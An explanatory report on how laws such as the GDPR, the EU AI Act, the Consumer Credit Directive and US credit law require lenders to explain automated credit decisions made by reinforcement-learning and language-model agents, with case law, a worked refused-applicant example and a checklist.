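# Explaining automated decisions made by learning agents: legal duties, records and verification

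## How a learning agent comes to decide about a person

Banks, insurers, employers and public agencies leave a growing number of decisions about people to software. An automated decision is one that a computer system reaches without a human weighing the case. Data-protection, credit and AI laws give the person concerned a right to an explanation of some of these decisions. That right is easiest to honour when somebody wrote the decision rule down beforehand. A learning agent has no such rule and chooses its actions by a policy in the technical sense, meaning a trained mapping from what it observes to what it does.

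In Hamburg, an algorithm rejected credit card applications from several customers with good credit standing, with no human involved, and the customers asked for the reasons. The city's data-protection commissioner fined the company 492,000 euros for violating their rights, according to the press release *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (HmbBfDI, 2025). If the algorithm was a list of rules, an employee could have looked up the relevant one and told the customers. *Deep opacity in AI* (Müller, 2025) uses the term shallow opacity for cases where the bank doesn't tell the applicant something it could find out. In standard or "black box" opacity, the bank's own analysts don't know the reasons either. A learning agent tends to create this second kind of opacity, because nobody wrote the rule that refused the applicant.

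### Scorecards, predictions and decisions

Lenders have traditionally automated lending decisions with a scorecard. An analyst adds points for income and subtracts points for missed payments, and the lender approves everyone who scores above a cutoff. Lenders often use statistics to set the points, but a person chooses the characteristics, can see every number and is responsible for the cutoff.

A predictive model replaces the points with a probability that a new borrower will default, which it estimates from records of past loans and how they turned out. Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank, uses one called nuFormer, built on the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models. Its internal weights are learned, not written by hand. As *CredWise* (2026), which presents a credit-risk system, points out, a default probability alone may not be enough for a lending decision,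 and somebody at the lender has to decide how much risk is too much. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, distinguish prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. In those terms, a lender that uses a default model with a written cutoff has handed only the prediction to the model.

A learning agent takes over the decision too, and that changes what a refusal means. In *Simulating Eutopia* (2026), a simulated lending agent earns the interest when an approved applicant repays, loses the whole loan when the applicant defaults, and scores zero for a refusal. Write *l* for the loan, *τ* for the interest rate and *d* for the probability of default. Approving is then worth, on average,

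τ · l · (1 − d) − l · d

which is positive only if d is below τ / (1 + τ). At 5% interest that limit is a little under 4.8%. An applicant with a 6% risk of default, who would repay 94 times in 100, loses the lender 13 euros on average on a loan of 1,000. An agent that has learned to maximise this score will refuse her, and the refusal does not amount to a prediction that she will default.

The agent in that simulation never sees *d*. It has to learn from rewards alone which applicants are worth lending to, and refusing an applicant gives it no evidence, since nobody finds out whether she would have repaid.

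### Training, step by step

Agents of this kind are trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error against a numerical score. Bousoulas and Grassitelli (2025) describe a small and unusually complete case in *AI-Powered Credit Limit Decisions for Revolving Credit*. They trained two agents to adjust card limits on simulated customers at Advanzia Bank in Luxembourg.

Each agent receives five numbers about a customer: the current probability of default, the share of the limit in use, the three-month trend in that share, the present limit as a fraction of the maximum, and the default probability accumulated over twelve months. It then multiplies the limit by one of ten values, from 1.00 (no change) to 1.40. The reward function, which scores the agent's behaviour during training, is expected revenue minus expected loss. Expected revenue is the balance times the interest rate times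 the chance that the customer does not default. Expected loss is the balance times the chance of default times the share the bank could not recover.

Training starts from random choices. One of the two agents went through 500 simulated runs with 1,000 customers, and its share of random actions fell from 100% to 5% over the first 350. After each action *a* in a state *s*, the simulator returns a reward *r* and the customer's next state *s′*. The algorithm then corrects its running estimate Q(s, a) of all the reward that will follow from that action:

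Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The term in brackets is the difference between the old estimate and a better-informed one, which adds the reward just received to the best total the agent now expects from the next state. The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. (Advanzia's version uses two copies of the network, one to pick the best next action and one to value it, which reduces overestimation.) Once the estimates settle, the policy is to take the action with the highest Q.

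The agent is never told what limit a given customer ought to have. In supervised learning, the method behind most predictive models, every past loan is labelled with its outcome. The network that holds the agent's estimates has two layers of 128 units, with roughly 19,000 adjustable numbers. This is very small by current standards, but still far too many numbers for anyone to read as a rule.

The reward function does not determine the policy either. Advanzia's two agents had the same observations, actions and, apart from rescaling, reward function, but used different learning algorithms. After 24 simulated months, one had raised the average limit to about 8,400 euros and the other to about 8,800, with steady monthly profits of roughly 24,000 and 27,000 euros respectively. Some customers must have had different limits under the two agents, and the bank's stated aim does not explain the difference.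 *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (Rawat, 2026) adds that such methods are sensitive to how training starts and can settle on an inferior policy without any diagnostic sign.

In *Optimizing Credit Limit Adjustments Under Adversarial Goals Using Reinforcement Learning*, Alfonso-Sánchez, Solano and colleagues (2023) built an agent that sets credit limits, using data from the Latin American delivery and payments app Rappi. They trained it in a simulator because raising limits more or less at random would treat real customers badly, and because the effect of a decision shows only three months later. The agent therefore learned from statistical models of how customers respond, and any error in those models could pass into its policy.

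When the developers stop training, they save the numbers and put that fixed version into service. It gives the same answer to the same observation, unless its policy includes a random draw, and does not change until the next release. Some lenders' systems keep learning while in use. The personal-loan system in *Multi-Treatment-DML* (2025) picks the credit offer with the best expected value over three months, but reserves a proportion of its decisions for exploration so that it can keep learning. For some borrowers, the correct explanation of their offer would be that the system was exploring.

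### Language-model agents

The other common kind of learning agent starts from a large language model, a neural network that developers first train to continue text. They then train it on examples of good answers and on preference data, which are judgements by people or another model about which of two answers is better. Some developers also write principles and train the model to give answers that fit them. This training shapes which outputs the agent favours, as the profit formula does at Advanzia. The lender usually has no part in the training. It takes a finished model and steers it with a prompt, a set of written instructions that accompanies each case.

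*AgentFairBench* (2026), a test for discrimination by such agents, contains a typical instruction. It tells the model that it is an automated loan underwriting assistant, and asks it to decide whether to approve the application and to assign an interest tier from 1 to 5. The instruction gives no weights or cutoff, so the model weighs a missed payment against a steady income according to whatever it learned in training. The benchmark also varies a further sentence or two, so that the model decides directly, reasons step by step first, stages a debate between an advocate and a sceptic, or may ask for one more piece of information. A lender can change how the agent reaches decisions by making similarly small edits.

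*The Housing Market Hands More Decisions to AI* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that these agents are moving deeper into the mortgage process, and *MortarBench* (Toles, Lu and colleagues, 2026) notes that firms have begun to use them alongside human loan officers. On the latter paper's benchmark, the best commercial model scored 80.8% on F1, a measure that penalises both false alarms and misses. The paper also found systematic biases in how the models judged people's foreignness. These were linked to non-English names, and an analyst would be unlikely to write them into a scorecard.

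In practice, systems combine these kinds. Advanzia's agents take their default probabilities from a predictive model that Bousoulas and Grassitelli kept separate so that the bank's risk staff could check it independently.

### What "why" can mean

An applicant who asks why a decision was made may want to know which data the system used, how those data led to the result, or what the agent's objective was. These answers come from different sources, so a lender can have a good answer to one question without being able to answer the others.

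The data behind a decision are often easy to identify, but they need not all be about the applicant. The Rappi agent observes how much its decisions about customers earlier in the queue have changed the company's provisions, the money set aside for expected losses. Once that change had passed 14% of the possible total, the agent offered increases more sparingly, so two customers with identical records could get different answers because of their places in the queue. *Reinforcement Learning in Credit Scoring and Underwriting* (2022) models a lender that can fund only some of the applicants in each round, so a refusal may depend on who else applied. An input can also be a conclusion drawn from other data, such as a default probability. Bousoulas and Grassitelli concede that a default probability may obscure why it changed, so an applicant who learns that hers was too high may still need to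 ask why.

Even a complete record of an agent's computation may not give a person a usable explanation of how the data led to the result. The Rappi agent stored its policy in a table of values rather than a neural network, so its makers could inspect it cell by cell. They still had to infer its reasons from its behaviour. The agent recommended a higher credit limit for 19% of customers and favoured those with payment rates above 90%. Alfonso-Sánchez and colleagues reasonably suggest that this could be because a customer who pays in full might spend more under a higher limit and begin to owe interest.

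An agent's training objective may differ from its learned goal. The training objective is what the developer set the training process to maximise, including the reward function and any preference data or written principles. The learned goal is what the trained agent tends to bring about. The developer can look up the training objective in its own files, but has to infer the learned goal from the agent's behaviour or internal workings.

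Müller points out that someone who asks why a bank rejected her card application wants a justification as well as a causal account. She wants to know whether the reasons were good ones, and even the most complete description of the computation does not tell her that. Müller does not expect an AI system to supply the justification. It has to come from the people who use the system.

### A refused applicant

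Take a lender whose agent opens accounts and adjusts credit limits. The lender, the applicant and every number below are invented. The limit-setting half of the job is the less visible one: Bord, Kovacs and Moran (2026), in *More Credit, More Debt*, a note from the US Federal Reserve, describe issuers' algorithms that often raise limits unasked, largely outside the view of card users. The lender trained this agent to maximise long-run profit and then froze it. For each application the agent estimates the value of approving, in euros, against zero for refusing:

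V = 0.05 × (monthly income − 1,500) − 40 × (missed payments) + 2 × (months at address) − 30

It approves if V is above 0. The applicant earns 2,100 euros a month, has missed one payment and has lived at her address for 10 months. So

V = 30 − 40 + 20 − 30 = −20

and the agent refuses her.

Training produced the numbers in this formula. Nobody at the lender chose the 40 or decided that a month at the same address should offset 40 euros of monthly income. The formula is used here only to make the arithmetic visible. A real policy would be a neural network with thousands or billions of numbers and no readable line like this one.

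## Working out which explanation duties apply

No single law covers every automated decision about a person. Even within the European Union, if a lender's agent rejects a loan applicant, the applicant may have rights under data-protection law, consumer credit law and the AI Act, each with its own conditions. To work out its duties, the lender can ask whether there was a decision about a person, whether software made it alone, whether the effect was serious enough for the law to apply, who owes the explanation, and whether the law is in force yet.

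These questions come mostly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018 and whose terms are used in later laws. Its duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. Article 22 forbids controllers to make fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It allows exceptions where the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, where a law authorises it, or where the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

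Articles 13 to 15 contain the explanation duty. For decisions of this kind, the controller must give "meaningful information about the logic involved", together with the significance and expected consequences for the person. Article 13 applies when the controller collects data from the person, Article 14 when it gets the data elsewhere, and Article 15 when the person asks. A refused applicant will usually rely on Article 15. The controller has a month to reply, or up to three months for complex requests. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice read Article 15 as a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the controller actually applied.

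### Is there a decision about a person?

It is usually obvious which explanation duties apply, but less so when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave a bank a score for a woman who had applied for a loan, and the bank refused her. She asked SCHUFA what information it held about her and how it had reached the score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it only sent information to banks, which made the decisions themselves.

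The Court of Justice rejected that argument on 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it when it enters into, carries out or ends a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always leads banks to refuse a consumer loan. The Court was also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant would have to ask the bank for the logic of a score it had not calculated, and SCHUFA, which knew the logic, would have no duty to explain it to her.

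A lender therefore gains little by calling its agent's output a recommendation, because what matters is how much weight the recipient gives it. The judgment sets no percentage, but a lender whose staff overturn one recommendation in three is in a much better position than one whose staff overturn one in a thousand. To show its position, a lender needs figures on how often its staff overturn recommendations.

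Learning agents also make it harder to tell what counts as a decision, because they act far more often than customers apply for loans. The agents at Advanzia Bank, for example, can choose to leave a customer's credit limit unchanged. Article 22 does not settle whether this is a decision about the customer, but the argument that it is becomes much stronger if she had asked for an increase.

### Did software take it alone?

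Having a person routinely approve a system's output without influencing the result does not take a decision out of Article 22. Under the EU regulators' 2018 joint guidelines on automated decision-making, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result and must look at all the relevant data.

The United Kingdom has put a version of this test into statute. Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, which replaced Article 22 on 5 February 2026, treat a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging that must consider how far the decision came from profiling, the automated evaluation of personal characteristics. The UK rules are otherwise looser than the EU's. They still closely restrict decisions using sensitive data, such as health records, but allow other significant decisions if the controller provides safeguards.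 The controller must give the person information about the decision, let her make representations and contest it, and arrange human intervention if she wants it. She also keeps her right to ask about the logic.

In its January 2026 report, *ICO tech futures: Agentic AI*, the UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, says it expects agents to increase automated decision-making and make it harder to tell which company in a supply chain is the controller. It also says that organisations remain responsible under data-protection law for the agents they use.

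California has a similar test. Its privacy agency's rules on automated decision technology cover systems that replace or substantially replace human decision-making in lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. A human counts as involved only if she knows how to interpret the output, reviews it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. If no human is involved in this way, the business must tell people beforehand that it uses the technology. On request, it must also explain the logic by which the technology processed their information and how it used the output. Trade secrets are exempt. Lenders have a much larger exemption because California's privacy act does not cover personal information that falls under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the federal law on financial privacy. Consumer lenders hold a great deal of this information, so Californians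 who are refused credit will often have to rely on federal credit law to learn why.

### The Uber fine

In August 2026 the Dutch data-protection authority fined Uber 824,990,000 euros for automated decisions about its drivers. It was the second-largest GDPR fine up to then, according to the Reuters report *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* (Sterling, 2026). The case began in France, where 171 drivers complained through a human-rights association, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme. It went to the Dutch authority because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam.

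The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, summarised the decision in *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* (2026). Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's systems temporarily blocked drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently removed some drivers whose ratings stayed low. The authority found that this broke the ban in Article 22 and that Uber had told drivers less about the automation than Article 13 requires. Uber has since stopped the violations.

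The French regulator, CNIL, also worked on the case, and its *Automated decisions* (2026) explains why the blocks fell under Article 22. No human took part at any stage, and a driver with a blocked account can't take rides or earn money, whether the block is temporary or permanent.

Uber disputes much of this. It told Reuters that its policies include human review and a chance to challenge a suspension, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that it had never automated permanent removal. It also called the fine disproportionate, because in 2021 it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings. Sterling reported that the authority calculated the fine as a fraction of Uber's 2025 turnover. The small number of drivers may help Uber argue for a lower fine, but Article 22 protects each person individually, however few are affected. The dispute over permanent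 removals is a factual one about whether somebody reviewed each case before the account closed and could have kept it open. Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling.

### Is the effect serious enough?

Refusing credit clearly meets this test, because the GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a significant effect.

It is less certain that the duties cover changes to an existing credit limit. In their 2018 guidelines, the regulators give the example of a card company that cuts a customer's limit because of how other people in her area shop, and say the effect could be significant. The agent trained on data from Rappi raises a similar concern, because it became more sparing with increases as its earlier decisions about other customers added to the company's provisions. An increase the customer didn't ask for is harder to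 classify. It gives her more credit but may also leave her with more debt, and the effect will depend on her circumstances.

### Laws that also cover decisions by people

Several laws require an explanation even if a human made the final decision. The most important for lenders in the EU is the new Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225). Article 18(8) applies where a creditworthiness assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data, a much broader condition than "solely". The consumer can then obtain a "clear and comprehensible explanation" of the assessment from the creditor, give their own view, and ask for a review of both the assessment and the decision. The explanation must cover the logic, risks and significance of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. The directive covers most consumer credit up to 100,000 euros, but not mortgages.

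Article 11 of the Platform Work Directive gives people who work through apps a similar right to an explanation of any decision that an automated system made or supported. If the platform restricts, suspends or closes an account, or refuses payment, it must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. Another article requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close an account. If these rules had been in force in 2018, Uber's drivers could have obtained an explanation without having to show that no human was involved.

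Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers more sectors. It applies when a deployer relies on the output of a high-risk system to decide about someone, provided the system's use appears in Annex III, the Act's catalogue of sensitive uses. Annex III includes assessing a person's creditworthiness and many uses in employment, education and public services. It also includes critical infrastructure, but Article 86 excludes those systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, she can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where other EU law does not already provide this right.

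American credit law treats human and automated decisions alike. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a creditor must tell an applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Saying that she failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. The same duty applies when a creditor refuses a customer's request for more credit, and to many unfavourable changes to an existing account. The Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires a lender that used a credit report to name the agency that supplied it.

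The federal guidance on these notices is less settled than the duty itself. In circulars from 2022 and 2023, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said that a creditor can't use the complexity of its algorithm as an excuse for not giving specific reasons. In May 2025 the Bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in a single notice, and a lender should check any circular against that list before relying on it. The duty comes from the statute and the regulation, which the circulars only interpreted, so withdrawing guidance doesn't change it.

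### Who owes the explanation?

Each law has a different name for the party that must explain a decision, but when a lender runs its own agent, that party is nearly always the lender.

| Law | Must software decide alone? | Who owes the explanation | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 13–15 and 22 | Yes | Controller | 25 May 2018 |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | Yes | Controller | 5 February 2026 |
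| AI Act, Article 86 | No | Deployer | 2 August 2026 or 2 December 2027 |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | No | Creditor | 20 November 2026 |
| Platform Work Directive, Article 11 | No | Labour platform | 2 December 2026 |
| California's automated decision rules | Yes, or nearly | Business using the technology | 1 January 2027 |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | No | Creditor | Already in force |

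The two directives bind companies only through national law, so the exact wording of the duties depends on where the lender or platform operates. If a country is late in passing its law, the duties also start later there.

Under the AI Act, a provider develops a system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, and a deployer uses it. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up version of the amended Act, shows that "putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use. A lender that trains its own agent is therefore both provider and deployer. A lender that buys a finished language model and steers it with a prompt is at least the deployer, and the explanation duty falls on it even though it did not train the model. The Act also applies to lenders outside the EU if the agent's output is used there.

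Under SCHUFA, if a vendor runs the agent and the lender almost always follows the result it receives, the vendor may be making an automated decision of its own. The applicant could then ask the vendor for the logic under Article 15, while the lender would still have its duties as a creditor.

### Is Article 86 in force?

The AI Act's right to an explanation has two plausible starting dates. Regulation 2026/1744, which the EU published on 24 July 2026, postponed much of the Act days before it was due to apply. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, but Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III will apply to Annex III systems only from 2 December 2027. Those sections cover how systems are classified as high-risk, the requirements for such systems, and the obligations of the companies that make and use them.

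Article 113, which sets the starting dates, does not list Article 86 (in Chapter IX) among the postponed provisions, so on a literal reading Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. Legislators could have added it to the list when they postponed the other provisions. Annex III, which includes credit assessment, is not on the list either.

The opposite reading starts from the term "high-risk", which Article 3 does not define. Article 6 classifies the systems in Annex III as high-risk, except those that pose no significant risk, but it is in the postponed Section 1. On this reading, no Annex III system is legally high-risk until December 2027, so Article 86 has nothing to apply to before then. If Article 86 applied earlier, deployers would have to explain systems before providers owed them the documentation that the postponed sections require.

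The second reading seems stronger, because a right that depends on a classification can hardly begin before the classification takes effect. It is weaker for credit than for some other uses, though, because Article 6 never exempts a system that profiles people, so there is little doubt how a credit agent will be classified. A lender that refused to explain a decision solely because of the postponement would be taking a risk.

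Article 111(2) adds a rule for older systems. In the 2024 text, the Act applies to operators (including deployers) of high-risk systems already on the market or in service before 2 August 2026 only if the design of those systems changes significantly afterwards. The Commission's proposal for the 2026 amendments moved the cut-off to the day Chapter III begins to apply. Under the 2024 cut-off, the rule does not exempt an agent that a lender first used in September 2026. Under the Commission's version, that agent would count as an old system, as would every other credit agent now in use. Article 86 would then have practically no effect before December 2027, even if it is formally in force. A lender should take the cut-off from the amended text itself.

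It is also unclear what counts as a significant change to a learning agent. The Act's preamble treats the term as equivalent in substance to "substantial modification", which Article 3 defines partly as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in its first conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the Act's requirements). Routine retraining might not count if the provider planned it. But an agent that went into service before the requirements applied may never have had a conformity assessment, in which case there is no plan to compare the retraining with.

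The starting date of Article 86 matters less for ordinary consumer credit. The article applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right to an explanation, and the GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive together cover most refusals. The date matters more in cases such as a mortgage where a loan officer seriously weighs an agent's recommendation before deciding. The officer's involvement may take the case out of Article 22 of the GDPR, and the directive does not cover mortgages.

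### Could the GDPR's explanation right change?

The European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. European Digital Rights (EDRi, 2026), a network of civil-liberties groups, opposes them and argues that the new Article 22 would turn a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions. A controller could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. The proposal would also let controllers refuse access requests, or charge for them, on grounds such as abuse. This could affect explanations more directly than the change to Article 22, because people have to request the information that Article 15 entitles them to.

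Access requests have been useful in practice. A Swiss group, PersonalData.io, helped Uber drivers request data about the algorithmic decisions that affected their work, and those efforts eventually led to the Dutch investigation. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports on a European Trade Union Institute study, which concludes that the proposal weakens the data-protection rights of all workers in the EU.

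The Council, which represents the member states, seems to have moved away from the Commission's position on Article 22. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early compromise text had apparently dropped the change to the article's structure. Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* (2026) reported that a revised text in May extended recital 38 to specify that individuals have the right not to be subject to automated processing, with exceptions. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White's summary, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (2026), covers the definition of personal data, AI training, cookies and incident reporting, and mentions no change to Articles 15 or 22. This omission is consistent with the earlier drafts but is weak evidence about the final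 wording.

Parliament has not settled its position. In June two of its committees published a joint draft that largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions and individual rights from an earlier committee draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects Parliament to agree a common position in February 2027, after which it can negotiate with the Council. Articles 15 and 22 apply in their present form until a law resulting from those negotiations takes effect.

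### The refused applicant's rights

Suppose the lender in the example is in the EU and its agent refused the applicant on 3 December 2026. The agent valued her application at −20 euros, and the lender sent the refusal without anyone looking at it. The refusal is a decision about a person, made by software alone, and refusing credit is significant enough. The lender is the controller under the GDPR, the creditor under the Consumer Credit Directive and the deployer under the AI Act.

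She can ask for the logic behind the decision under Article 15 of the GDPR. If her country has brought the directive into national law, she can also ask for an explanation of the creditworthiness assessment and a review of the refusal. The lender can answer her without resolving the dispute over Article 86. It also needs an exception to the ban in Article 22, however well it explains the decision. The most likely exception is that the automated decision is necessary for the contract.

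Suppose a loan officer saw the −20 and confirmed the refusal. If she confirms nearly everything, the GDPR analysis probably stays the same. If she studied the file and could have approved the loan, Article 22 no longer applies, and neither does Article 15's firm duty to explain the logic. The applicant keeps her rights under the Consumer Credit Directive, however, because the assessment still involved automated processing.

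In Britain, the fully automated refusal would fall under Articles 22A to 22D, and the lender would have to tell her about the decision and let her contest it. An American lender would have to give her the specific principal reasons for the refusal, whether a person or a machine made the decision. It could not just tell her that the agent had assigned her application a value below zero, because that amounts to saying she missed the qualifying score.

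## What a legally sufficient explanation must contain

The GDPR requires "meaningful information about the logic involved" but defines neither "meaningful" nor "logic", and scholars disagreed for years about whether the phrase gave people a right to an explanation at all. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) settled the question in 2025, ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) that it does. The judgment is now the main authority on what the explanation must contain, for credit and for every other automated decision under Article 22.

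### A phone contract for ten euros a month

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, called CK in the court papers, a contract that would have cost 10 euros a month. The operator relied on an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which had found her creditworthiness insufficient. CK went to the Austrian data-protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The agency challenged the order in court, arguing that trade secrecy meant it did not have to disclose more than it already had.

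The agency had told CK that it weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally. In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court found this insufficient, and its ruling became final. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, then decided that the agency had done enough, although it had told CK nothing more. CK challenged the city's decision in the Vienna Administrative Court.

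That court noticed that the assessment behind the refusal treated CK as unable to pay 10 euros a month, even though the information she had received showed very good credit standing. It appointed an expert to determine what the agency had to disclose to her. The expert's minimum was the personal data behind each factor, the mathematical formula, the value CK received on each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. So that CK could check this information, the agency would also have to list other scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The expert wanted at least 25 comparable cases without anonymisation, according to *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Richard de la Tour, 2024), the opinion of the case's Advocate General, an independent adviser to the Court.

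The list would have exposed other people's data and the formula the agency was trying to protect. The Vienna court therefore referred six questions to the Court of Justice, mainly asking how much detail makes an explanation meaningful, whether CK must be able to check that the explanation is true, and what happens if the necessary details are secret or concern other people. The Court of Justice answered on 27 February 2025, more than five years after the ruling CK was trying to enforce.

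### What the Court required

The CJEU held that CK could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using her personal data to reach a specific result. It reasoned that the right to an explanation exists so that a person subject to an automated decision can effectively give her view and contest it, which she can't do without understanding the reasons for the decision. The explanation must therefore cover both how the mechanism works and why it gave this result.

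Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, because neither is concise and intelligible. The controller must explain the decision even when the system is complex. A lender with a neural-network agent therefore can't meet its duty by sending the applicant a file of weights or telling her that the network is too complicated to explain. Richard de la Tour would let a controller disclose its algorithm voluntarily if it also explains the algorithm in terms the person affected can understand.

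The judgment's one practical suggestion is that, for profiling like that in CK's case, the Vienna court could find it sufficiently transparent to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on a consumer-law blog, presents this as a required part of every explanation, but the judgment leaves the matter to the Vienna court. A lender has good reason to include such a statement but can't assume it will be enough by itself.

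For learning agents, "actually applied" may be the most demanding part of the standard. If the agency's real assessment of CK differed from the one it had described to her, it had to explain the procedure that produced the real one. A lender is in a similar position if it explains its agent using a simpler model that it did not use to decide. The judgment doesn't specify how closely such a model must approximate the agent.

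It is also unclear whether the explanation must include weights. Richard de la Tour wanted it to describe the method, the criteria and their weighting in enough detail for the person to verify a causal link between the method and the result. The Court adopted much of his reasoning but did not repeat these requirements. Under the judgment's provisional English text, the person must be able to understand which of her data the controller used. The press release, the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how they have been used", but it does not bind the Court. In practice, it is hard to explain how a lender used someone's income without at least saying whether it counted for a lot or a little.

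### Trade secrets

Austrian law generally denied people access to information if disclosure would compromise a business or trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not permit such a rule, because it requires the interests to be weighed in each case. A controller that considers part of the information secret must give that part to the data-protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The same applies to information that contains other people's personal data.

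Richard de la Tour expected few real conflicts between trade secrecy and the right to an explanation, since the person has no right to the algorithm itself. A lender may reasonably claim secrecy for the exact terms of its reward function or the full text of its prompt, but would have a much harder time claiming secrecy for the fact that a missed payment counted against the applicant.

The judgment leaves the procedure largely open. *CJEU landmark ruling on the right of access and automated decision-making* (2025), by the law firm CMS, points out that nobody yet knows how much a company will have to hand over or what security the authority will provide, and suggests that this uncertainty may deter companies from claiming secrecy. It also reports that on the day of the judgment the privacy group noyb filed a complaint against a Swedish bank that had cited trade secrets to avoid explaining how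 it calculated a mortgage rate.

### What happened next in Austria

On 11 March 2025, twelve days after the judgment, the Austrian data-protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade body for financial service providers about the right of access in credit scoring. An Austrian court has since applied the judgment to a credit agency that had denied making automated decisions. PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* reports that the court found calculating the score to be an automated decision if third parties rely on it substantially, and required the agency to explain the procedures and principles it had actually applied.

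Another Austrian decision, which noyb (2025) published in redacted form, found several violations by a company that automatically calculated a "RiskIndicator" for a man and passed it on. The company had failed to inform him of the automated decision-making and its logic under Article 14, and had violated his right of access under Article 15. The calculation itself also broke the ban in Article 22, so answering his access request in full would not have made the scoring lawful.

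In June 2026 Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), limited the right to an explanation to cases where a decision has actually been made. A mail-order company had looked up a man's credit score in April 2019, and a lower court had held that he was entitled to an explanation because such a score could lead to an automatic refusal of payment by instalments or invoice. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof overturned that ruling because the lower court had not established that there had been a specific decision about him. An explanation under Article 15 must therefore refer to an identifiable decision, so a general description of how the system treats people is not enough.

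### What Article 86 adds

Where Article 86 of the AI Act applies, the explanation must cover the "role of the AI system" in the procedure and the "main elements of the decision". The first requirement covers how people and software shared the work, which the GDPR standard barely addresses because it is written for decisions made by software alone. If a loan officer studied the agent's recommendation before refusing a mortgage, the lender would have to say what the agent recommended, at what stage, and how much the officer relied on it.

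The "main elements of the decision" seem to cover the whole decision, including anything the officer added. If the agent recommended the loan but the officer refused it because she doubted the valuation of the house, an accurate description of the agent's logic would leave out the reason for the refusal. However, "main elements" sounds less detailed than "procedure and principles actually applied", and the article doesn't mention personal data. CMS reported in March 2025 that a court had referred questions about Article 86(1) to the Court of Justice, so the two standards may converge.

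### A checklist

The table combines the two standards and applies them to the invented applicant whom the lender's agent refused on 3 December 2026. The first column lists what to include, and the second gives the source of each requirement or recommendation.

| Element | Basis | In the applicant's case |
|---|---|---|
| The decision in question | Verwaltungsgerichtshof | The refusal of 3 December 2026 |
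| The role of software and staff | GDPR, Article 15; AI Act, Article 86 | The agent decided alone |
| Her personal data, including data the lender generated | CJEU | Income of 2,100 euros, one missed payment, 10 months at her address, a value of −20 euros |
| Other inputs that affected the result | CJEU, by interpretation | None |
| The procedure | CJEU | The agent estimates what approval is worth to the lender and refuses unless the value is above zero |
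| The principles or criteria | CJEU; weights recommended by Richard de la Tour | Income and time at an address count in favour, missed payments count heavily against |
| The main reasons for this result | CJEU; AI Act, Article 86 | The missed payment outweighed what her income added |
| Data that would have changed the result | CJEU, as a suggestion | With no missed payment, the agent would have approved |
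| Significance and consequences | GDPR, Article 15 | No account, and any effect on later applications |
| Anything the lender withholds | CJEU | The lender gives it to the authority or court |

The row on other inputs is based on the judgment's description of the "logic involved" as covering the use of "personal data and other data". This matters for an agent like Rappi's, whose decision about one customer could depend on its earlier decisions about others. If a customer did not get an increase for that reason, an explanation based only on her own records would mislead her.

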